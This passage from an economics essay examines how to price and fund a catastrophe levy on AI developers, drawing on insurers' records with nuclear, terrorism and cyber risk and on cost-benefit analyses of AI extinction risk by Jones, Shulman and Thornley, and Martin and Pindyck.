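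Even if every expert answers honestly, the survey might not produce an accurate fee. The scoring method can reward experts for reporting what they believe, but nobody can check those beliefs against a catastrophe that has not happened. Honest forecasters disagree by a factor of more than 50 about the probability of extinction from AI, and the fee would vary just as much. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

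The survey also has to distinguish between developers. Trout's sample question asks how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If every question took that form, careful and reckless developers would owe the same fee for models trained with the same amount of computing power. Trout mentions individualized fees, which would require separate questions about each developer and access to confidential information about its safeguards.

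Trout would return the fees to the industry through quadratic financing, in which the government supplements private contributions, adding more when a project has many contributors. If four developers each gave $1 million to a safety project, the standard formula would bring the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing to a $4 million contribution from a single developer. This could pay for research that helps everyone but no firm wants to fund alone.

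Trout is designing a federal backstop for AI disasters that cost more than about $10 billion, and warns that a badly designed one would subsidize AI companies. Whether it does depends on the fee, so a government that promised the backstop before it could set a credible fee would risk subsidizing them.

### What a flat levy does to care

The US oil spill fund shows the basic problem with a flat rate. Its tax is the same for every barrel, whether a careful or a careless company handles the oil. The tax may slightly reduce oil use, but it gives companies no reason to buy safer equipment.

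Suppose five equally risky AI developers share a levy equally, with α = 1.0. One of them finds a precaution that would halve its chance of causing an event and save the fund $40 million a year in expected payouts. If the levy fell by that amount, the developer would save only $8 million, and its four competitors would save the other $32 million. The developer would therefore reject the precaution if it cost $20 million a year.

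A fully risk-rated levy would give the developer the whole $40 million, so the developer would take the precaution. But with losses limited to $10 quadrillion, the precaution would prevent about $171 million of expected harm a year. Because the fund is capped, even this levy would reward less than a quarter of that benefit. Requiring the responsible firm to repay the fund would strengthen the incentive, as long as the firm could pay.

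Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that US nuclear plants once paid for government indemnity. The fee was a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller plant. Trout adds that the federal terrorism insurance program charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. He cites evidence that the program made insurers less careful than similar programs in other developed countries did. Despite this pricing, both US programs persuaded private insurers to cover more risk than they otherwise would have.

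The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do much better with AI, because judging each company's safety will be hard. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude premiums based on a company's size, sector and scale of deployment would discourage firms from expanding too fast. This is reasonable, but Trout concedes that crude premiums do not reward care. Insurers can partly make up for this by refusing to cover firms without certain safeguards, just as cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication.

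Risk-rated charges can work when someone can observe the risk. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer. An equivalent for AI would need several things:

- **Measurements that predict harm.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests using test scores and a system's safeguards to set prices when there are too few past losses.
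- **Independent checks.** Allen wants governments to license organizations that verify AI systems against auditable standards, so that a developer does not grade itself.
- **Frequent updates.** According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a yearly rating could describe a system that no longer exists.
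- **A duty to report incidents.** If the charge rises after every reported incident, firms have a reason to hide them.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to further obstacles, including opaque models, components that many systems share, and uncertainty about liability. Shared components are a particular problem for a risk-rated levy, because a firm with excellent safeguards may still depend on a defective model it did not build.

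Catastrophe bonds might let investors, rather than the government, price the risk. AI Frontiers likens the return investors receive to an insurance premium. If they demanded a higher return from one developer than from another for the same cover, the fund could charge the first developer a higher levy. But the investors would first need a reliable assessment of each developer.

### How well insurers have priced catastrophes

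Insurers' record with other hazards offers some evidence about whether anyone can price AI risk. Trout reviewed four cases and concluded that insurers price a catastrophe fairly well when they know they are covering it, but fail badly when they have not thought of it. He works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, although he says the company did not fund the research.

In 1981, researchers worked backwards from nuclear insurers' premiums and found that they implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The latest government study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. Insurers also inspect plants and add surcharges that correlate with regulators' findings. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the frequency of accidents and compare plants, but policy limits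 meant they didn't have to price the worst accidents.

Terrorism is the clearest example of failed pricing. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport later had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Since then, companies have built models of terrorism risk, although underwriters say the results are very uncertain.

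Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. A catastrophe fund could also have to cover losses it thought were excluded if the law establishing it did not say clearly which AI events it covered.

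Trout also counts cyber insurance as a success. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but they paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums that year. He attributes the jump in claims in 2020 and 2021 to the unforeseen effects of the pandemic, not to poor pricing. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because by his own benchmark paying out less than 40% of premiums is a sign of overcharging, and a few profitable years are little evidence that insurers have priced rare events correctly. In the running example, an insurer that charged a tenth of the right price would still make a profit in nine years out of ten.

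The nuclear and cyber insurers also used policy limits and exclusions to limit their possible losses. Their record therefore suggests that specialists could set a reasonable levy for a capped fund, but it provides almost no evidence that specialists could price the whole harm from an AI catastrophe, as a corrective charge requires.

### Signs of a badly set levy

Suppose the fund has collected $3 billion a year for two years when an event costs $20 billion. It has to borrow $14 billion. Repaying that from the levy would take nearly five years, even without interest, and the fund couldn't start to refill until then.

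A fund can go into debt even if its levy was high enough, because a new fund is always vulnerable. With α = 1.0, this one has about a 17% chance of facing an event larger than its balance before it is full, ignoring the effect of smaller claims. There is stronger evidence that the levy is too low if it cannot repay the debt before another event is likely, or if the government has to cancel the debt.

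A fund can go unused for years by chance. If the yearly chance of a covered event is 10%, there is a 35% chance of no event in ten years and a 12% chance of none in twenty. An unused fund could also mean that the levy is too high, that safety measures are working, or that the legal definition of a covered event is too narrow. Officials can test the last possibility by checking whether the fund has refused to pay for large losses caused by AI.

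Firms will ask for a lower levy after every quiet year, and once the fund is full, its interest income could make up for the lost revenue. But a levy close to zero gives firms almost no reason to be careful. A legislature could instead keep risk-rated charges and return the surplus to firms in equal amounts, so that safer firms would still pay less overall than riskier ones.

Developers can shrink the levy base by moving revenue abroad, training models just below the compute threshold, or selling AI as part of another product. If half of the $100 billion in revenue left the base, the rate for the remaining firms would have to rise from 3.1% to 6.1%, which would give them more reason to leave too. Officials should compare the levy base with separate measures of AI activity, such as chip sales or electricity use in data centers. If activity keeps growing while the base shrinks, they need to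 close the loopholes before they raise the rate.

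## How far to rely on cost-benefit analysis

Setting a corrective charge requires a value for all the expected harm from AI, which may be infinite or depend on an arbitrary limit. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money, can still answer many narrower questions.

### Comparing two policies

A government usually has to choose between two policies, and only the differences between them matter, so it rarely has to value a whole catastrophe. In the running example with α = 0.8 and no limit on losses, the expected loss is infinite, but events costing less than $100 billion contribute only about $600 million a year to it. A precaution that prevented a tenth of those events and did nothing about larger ones would be worth about $60 million a year, and the government should adopt it if it costs less than that.

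The comparison fails when a precaution affects the whole tail. A precaution that made events of every size a tenth less likely would have an infinite benefit, but so would one that made them a millionth less likely, and either would pass the analysis at any price. The same problem arises for welfare losses when no available policy meets Millner's convergence condition.

For extinction, the benefit of a policy is the reduction in probability multiplied by *V*, the value of avoiding extinction. *V* has to be finite, which requires a judgement like Weitzman's λ, but the analyst doesn't need to know the total probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 25% would value a safety test equally if they agreed that it removes one chance in a million. In practice they would probably disagree about the reduction too, since there is more to remove from a larger risk.

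### Jones's estimate for AI safety

How much of its income should society spend to make extinction from AI less likely? Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, lets one person stand for everyone and divide their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person should keep raising safety spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected future life. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

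*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

- **Effectiveness** is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's low figure is 0.01.
- **Risk** is the chance of extinction, which Jones puts at 1%.
- **Value of life** is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With a life at the usual $10 million and average consumption at $56,000, the ratio is about 180.

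Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its output.

This is only a rough guide, because the first two numbers change as spending rises. In the full model, Jones assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The best share to spend is then 15.8% of output a year for ten years. The table shows how this share changes when one assumption changes.

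| Change from the baseline | Best share of output per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

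In the book-chapter version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Stanford Graduate School of Business puts 1% at more than $310 billion a year and reports that the justified share exceeds 20% in some scenarios. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The average result was about 8%, but a third of the runs gave zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

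The simulations in which the best amount to spend is zero matter more than the average, because people disagree about the risk by more than Jones's simulations allow. With Jones's other inputs at their baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 0.24%. If the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is spread evenly over the years, the risk per decade is about 0.05%, and the best amount is zero. The best amount rises to about 12% of output with the AI researchers' median of 5%, and to about 30% with the AI safety leaders' 25%, so the choice of estimate changes the recommended spending by trillions of dollars.

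The effectiveness of safety spending is just as uncertain, and Jones's assumption about it may be too pessimistic for small budgets. In the baseline, spending $310 billion a year for ten years removes only about 3% of the total risk. The first few billion dollars of safety research could easily do better, since researchers would presumably start with the most promising projects. A result of zero is therefore a reason to doubt economy-wide sacrifices, but it doesn't justify ending funding for safety research.

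Jones bounds the loss by counting only the remaining lives of people alive today, at $10 million each. A higher bound raises the best share to spend, but less than proportionally, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The last row of the table also counts future people, which triples the bound and roughly doubles the spending. Multiplying the bound by 100 would raise the best share to about 60%.

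The bound also assumes that everyone dying is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares this with what the United States has paid to prevent asteroid strikes. By Chevalier's rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending reduced the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at $0.75 million each. Jones's calculation uses $7.5 million, after allowing for the ten years that pass before the risk arrives. With a value as low as Chevalier's, optimal spending in Jones's baseline would be zero.

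The asteroid figure is weak evidence about what people think extinction would cost, because a country that buys protection cheaply might have been willing to pay more. Chevalier also assumes that further spending would have bought safety at the same rate, and acknowledges that the implied value of a life would be higher if each extra dollar bought less safety.

Chevalier's point about other countries is more damaging to Jones's recommendation. Asteroid defense protects everyone, but the United States and Europe pay for nearly all of it. Other countries could likewise rely on American AI safety research without contributing, and some of them might take more risks to catch up if the United States slowed its AI development. A calculation that is right for humanity as a whole may therefore overstate what one government's spending can achieve.

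### The case from ordinary values for present lives

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion about spending without modelling the whole economy. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and their calculation goes as follows:

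1. The package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives after ten years. Discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

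With the authors' preferred inputs, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. Even with their cautious inputs, about four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

The 0.1 points are a judgement, and the argument for them is that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. This estimate is far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which removing 0.1 points of extinction risk would cost about a third of a year's US output, or $10 trillion. The two analyses therefore differ by a factor of about 25 on the cost of reducing risk by 0.1 points. Part of the gap may come from the choice of hazards. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the money goes to pandemic defenses such as vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new germs. The result is good evidence for the package as a whole, but it does not show how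 much of the money should go to AI.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately set a low bound on the loss by leaving out foreigners and future generations. They argue that a bound including everyone who might ever live would "overshoot" by justifying extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would reject this. They would instead add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. At $5 a year each, this would raise $1.65 billion for refuges that could help civilization recover.

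This is a sensible limit on what a democratic government can do. It is a weaker argument about how bad extinction would be, because voters could be wrong to care so little about future people. Only the political limit matters for a levy on AI companies.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Both calculations could approve a project that society should reject once it considers the others it is paying for. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example in which two disasters will each halve future consumption, η is 2, and preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and in the future. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent either disaster alone, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. Yet welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both, so it should prevent only one.

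Two effects work in opposite directions. An unprevented disaster makes people poorer, so the consumption saved by preventing another is worth more to them. Without the second disaster, society would pay only 33% of its consumption to prevent the first. But paying for one project also makes people poorer, so paying for a second is a greater sacrifice. Society would give up 60% of its consumption to prevent both disasters, rather than 80%.

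Martin and Pindyck turn this into a rule. For each catastrophe, let *w* be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent it and τ (tau) the share that prevention actually costs. The benefit and cost in terms of utility are

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−η) − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

When society prevents several catastrophes, the benefits *B* add up, but the costs multiply, because each one takes a share of what remains after the others. Once society has decided to prevent catastrophe 1, catastrophe 2 is worth preventing only if *B*₂/*K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁. In the example, *B* is 0.67 and *K* is 0.54 for both, so the ratio is 1.24, below the required 1.67.

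Choosing the best project and then the next best can also fail, because two cheaper projects may together beat the best single one. Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven hazards, which do not include AI, using figures they describe as very rough. When η is 2, society should prevent five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. When η is 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The calculation also requires η to be less than α + 1, the earlier condition for finite expected utility, so it cannot handle tails fat enough to make expected utility infinite.

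The benefit of a safety measure can depend on which others are in place, even when money is no constraint. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more. An agency that credited each with 0.5 points would overstate their joint effect by a third.

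A levy of $3 billion a year is about 0.01% of US output, too small to change the case for other projects, but spending Jones's 15.8% on AI safety would change it a great deal. His figure is therefore an upper limit on what society should spend if AI were its only large risk, and a government that also faces pandemics and nuclear war should expect to spend less on AI safety.

### Rules that avoid a full valuation

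A government could instead set a ceiling on risk, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decade, and find the cheapest way to stay below it. Analysts would then compare only the costs of different precautions, which they can estimate fairly well. But choosing a ceiling still implies a dollar value for avoiding catastrophe. If lowering the ceiling from 0.2% to 0.1% costs $500 billion, a government that does so is acting as though a catastrophe would cost at least $500 trillion. Applying the ceiling also requires an estimate of the risk, and estimates can conflict. If the ceiling for a nuclear plant were one serious accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the plant would have met it under the government's old estimate but far exceeded it under the estimate implied by insurers' premiums.

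Under a precautionary principle, governments should act before they know the probability of harm. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, discusses a strict version from the philosopher Daniel Steel, which would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strictest versions because precautions carry risks too, so a rule against all risk would forbid both action and inaction. For catastrophes, he defends a narrower principle, under which regulators should pay for a margin of safety against the worst outcomes even when they cannot estimate the probability reliably, while considering what the margin costs and whether it creates new dangers. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and regulators would again need something like a cost-benefit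 analysis to decide.

Frank accepts this and would use cost-benefit analysis to inform a decision, not to make it. Like Weitzman, Frank leans towards caution because too much optimism could be catastrophic, while too much pessimism wastes a known and manageable amount of money. Frank would cap the loss to stop society from paying almost anything to prevent extremely improbable disasters, but concedes that the cap may be somewhat arbitrary, so the problem of λ remains.

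Maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed it could never cross a street. Its defenders reserve it for cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities and people would lose little by giving up the possible gains. Even then it gives little help with AI policy, because almost every policy has the same worst possible outcome, extinction.

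Break-even analysis calculates how much a measure must reduce the chance of a disaster to be worth its cost. The required reduction is the cost divided by the size of the loss. A precaution that costs $50 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion event by one in 2,000. For a $10 trillion event, the required reduction is one in 200,000, and for extinction valued at $10 quadrillion, it is one in 200 million. On their cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 1,600.

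Break-even analysis works best when people have some idea of the true probability. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, spending $32 billion a year on pandemic defenses would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, so the defenses would have to prevent one in five, and people can sensibly discuss whether they would. Hardly anyone could say whether an AI safety test lowers the chance of extinction by one in 20 million or one in 2 billion. But the method still shows which number the decision depends on, and anyone who prefers another bound can quickly recalculate the answer.

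### Very small probabilities

If extinction would cost $10 quadrillion, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $10 million. Supporters of almost any project could claim that much, and nobody could disprove it. An opponent could just as easily claim that the project raises the chance by one in a billion, which would make it harmful. A rule that lets tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide everything, which philosophers call "fanaticism", could therefore justify funding or rejecting almost any project.

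One remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. In the running example, this remedy amounts to a loss cap. With α = 0.8, ignoring losses with a yearly chance below one in 100,000 means ignoring those above $100 trillion, and the expected loss is $3.6 billion a year. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raises the expected loss to $6.7 billion, and the threshold is no easier to justify than *H*.

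Whether a risk falls below a probability threshold also depends on how people describe it. An analyst would ignore a one-in-1,000 danger after dividing it into a thousand scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Applying the threshold to each precaution is worse, because a thousand small precautions could together remove most of a serious risk even though each would fall below the threshold on its own.

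It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the total risk. In most published forecasts, the probability of extinction from AI is far above Buffon's figure, so a government that accepts them cannot dismiss the risk as negligible. The government can still ask for evidence that a particular project reduces the risk. Requiring a plausible mechanism and a test that could show the project failing would exclude most fanatical claims without a threshold.

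### The risks of caution

Steel argues that cutting greenhouse gas emissions could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so a precautionary principle can recommend it without contradiction. This argument is harder to make for delaying AI, because a delay could postpone medical advances that would save many lives, or give the lead to a less careful developer.

Jones examined the first of these costs in an earlier model, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. In slides from August 2025, Jones reports that people with η = 1 would accept a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for the growth. With η at 2 or 3 they would accept 2% at most, because extra consumption then means less to people who are already well off. But if AI also halved death rates, people would accept about 25% even with η = 3. People in this model care only about their own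 total chance of dying, so death from cancer or from AI counts the same.

That result depends on the assumption that we must either develop AI now or never have its benefits. *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes and extends the model online, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows some growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Growiec and Prettner find that in some cases the best choice is not to develop transformative AI at all. A delay is therefore easiest to defend when it is short and developers use it to reduce the risk. A long delay needs stronger evidence because people who would have lived with better medicine will die in the meantime.

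These objections apply much less to a catastrophe fund. A levy of about 3% of revenue might slow the industry slightly, but it would not stop anyone from developing a medicine.

### The fund or prevention

Finally, the designer has to choose whether to put the next dollar into the fund or into prevention. Suppose the fund already holds $20 billion and another $50 million a year is available. If firms could earn 5 percentage points more on their money than the fund earns on government bonds, keeping another $1 billion in the fund would cost $50 million a year. The same $50 million could instead pay for safety research, inspections or stronger defenses.

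A larger fund moves money from AI firms to victims who would otherwise go unpaid, without reducing the harm itself. The transfer is beneficial because the victims need the money more. If they have lost half their consumption and η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to them as to the firms' owners, so each dollar transferred produces a net gain of three dollars. The first row of the table multiplies that gain by the expected payments from the extra $1 billion. The second row shows how far prevention must reduce the number of events to be worth $50 million a year, if no event can cost more than $10 quadrillion.

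| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit of another $1 billion in the fund | $3 million | $15 million | $27 million |
| Reduction in events needed to justify the same spending on prevention | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |

On these assumptions, the extra $1 billion is not worth its cost in any column. It would be worth the cost if the victims had lost nine-tenths of their consumption, because a dollar would then be worth a hundred times as much to them. If a government backstop would pay them anyway, the benefit would be close to zero. The case for a bigger fund therefore depends mostly on who the victims are and whether anyone else would help them. The case for prevention depends far more on the tail, because prevention also avoids losses above the fund's cap.

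The table treats deaths as if they were lost money, which favors the fund. If an AI failure killed 1,000 people, an analyst using $10 million per life would record a loss of $10 billion. The fund could pay that amount to their families and replace the lost income many times over, but the people who died would gain nothing. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, not what would compensate them for dying. Martin and Pindyck estimate that society would pay at least as much to avoid the death of 1% of the population as to avoid a 5% fall in consumption. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. The case for prevention is stronger for hazards that kill more people, and the fund has no value if everyone dies.

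Nobody can be sure that preventive spending, such as safety research, works, whereas a dollar in a well-invested fund will still be there when a victim needs it. Victims of a company's negligence also have a claim to compensation, whether or not paying them is the most efficient use of the money. These are good reasons to have a fund that can promptly pay the claims from an ordinary disaster, but weaker reasons to keep enlarging it for disasters that would mainly kill people.

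The same levy can pay for both the fund and prevention. Jones suggests taxing the specialized chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. In the earlier example, $2 billion of the yearly levy went towards filling the fund. Once the fund is full, the government could keep collecting that $2 billion and spend it on prevention. That amount is less than 1% of the $310 billion a year that Jones considers justified in most scenarios.

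Waiting until the fund is full to spend on prevention could be a mistake, because the most dangerous years may come while it is still filling. Sending half of the money to prevention from the start would make the fund fill half as fast. The chance that losses from an event exceed the balance before the fund is full would rise from about 17% to about 31%. A government credit line, repaid from future levies, could cover that shortfall, but it could not reverse deaths that earlier prevention would have avoided.
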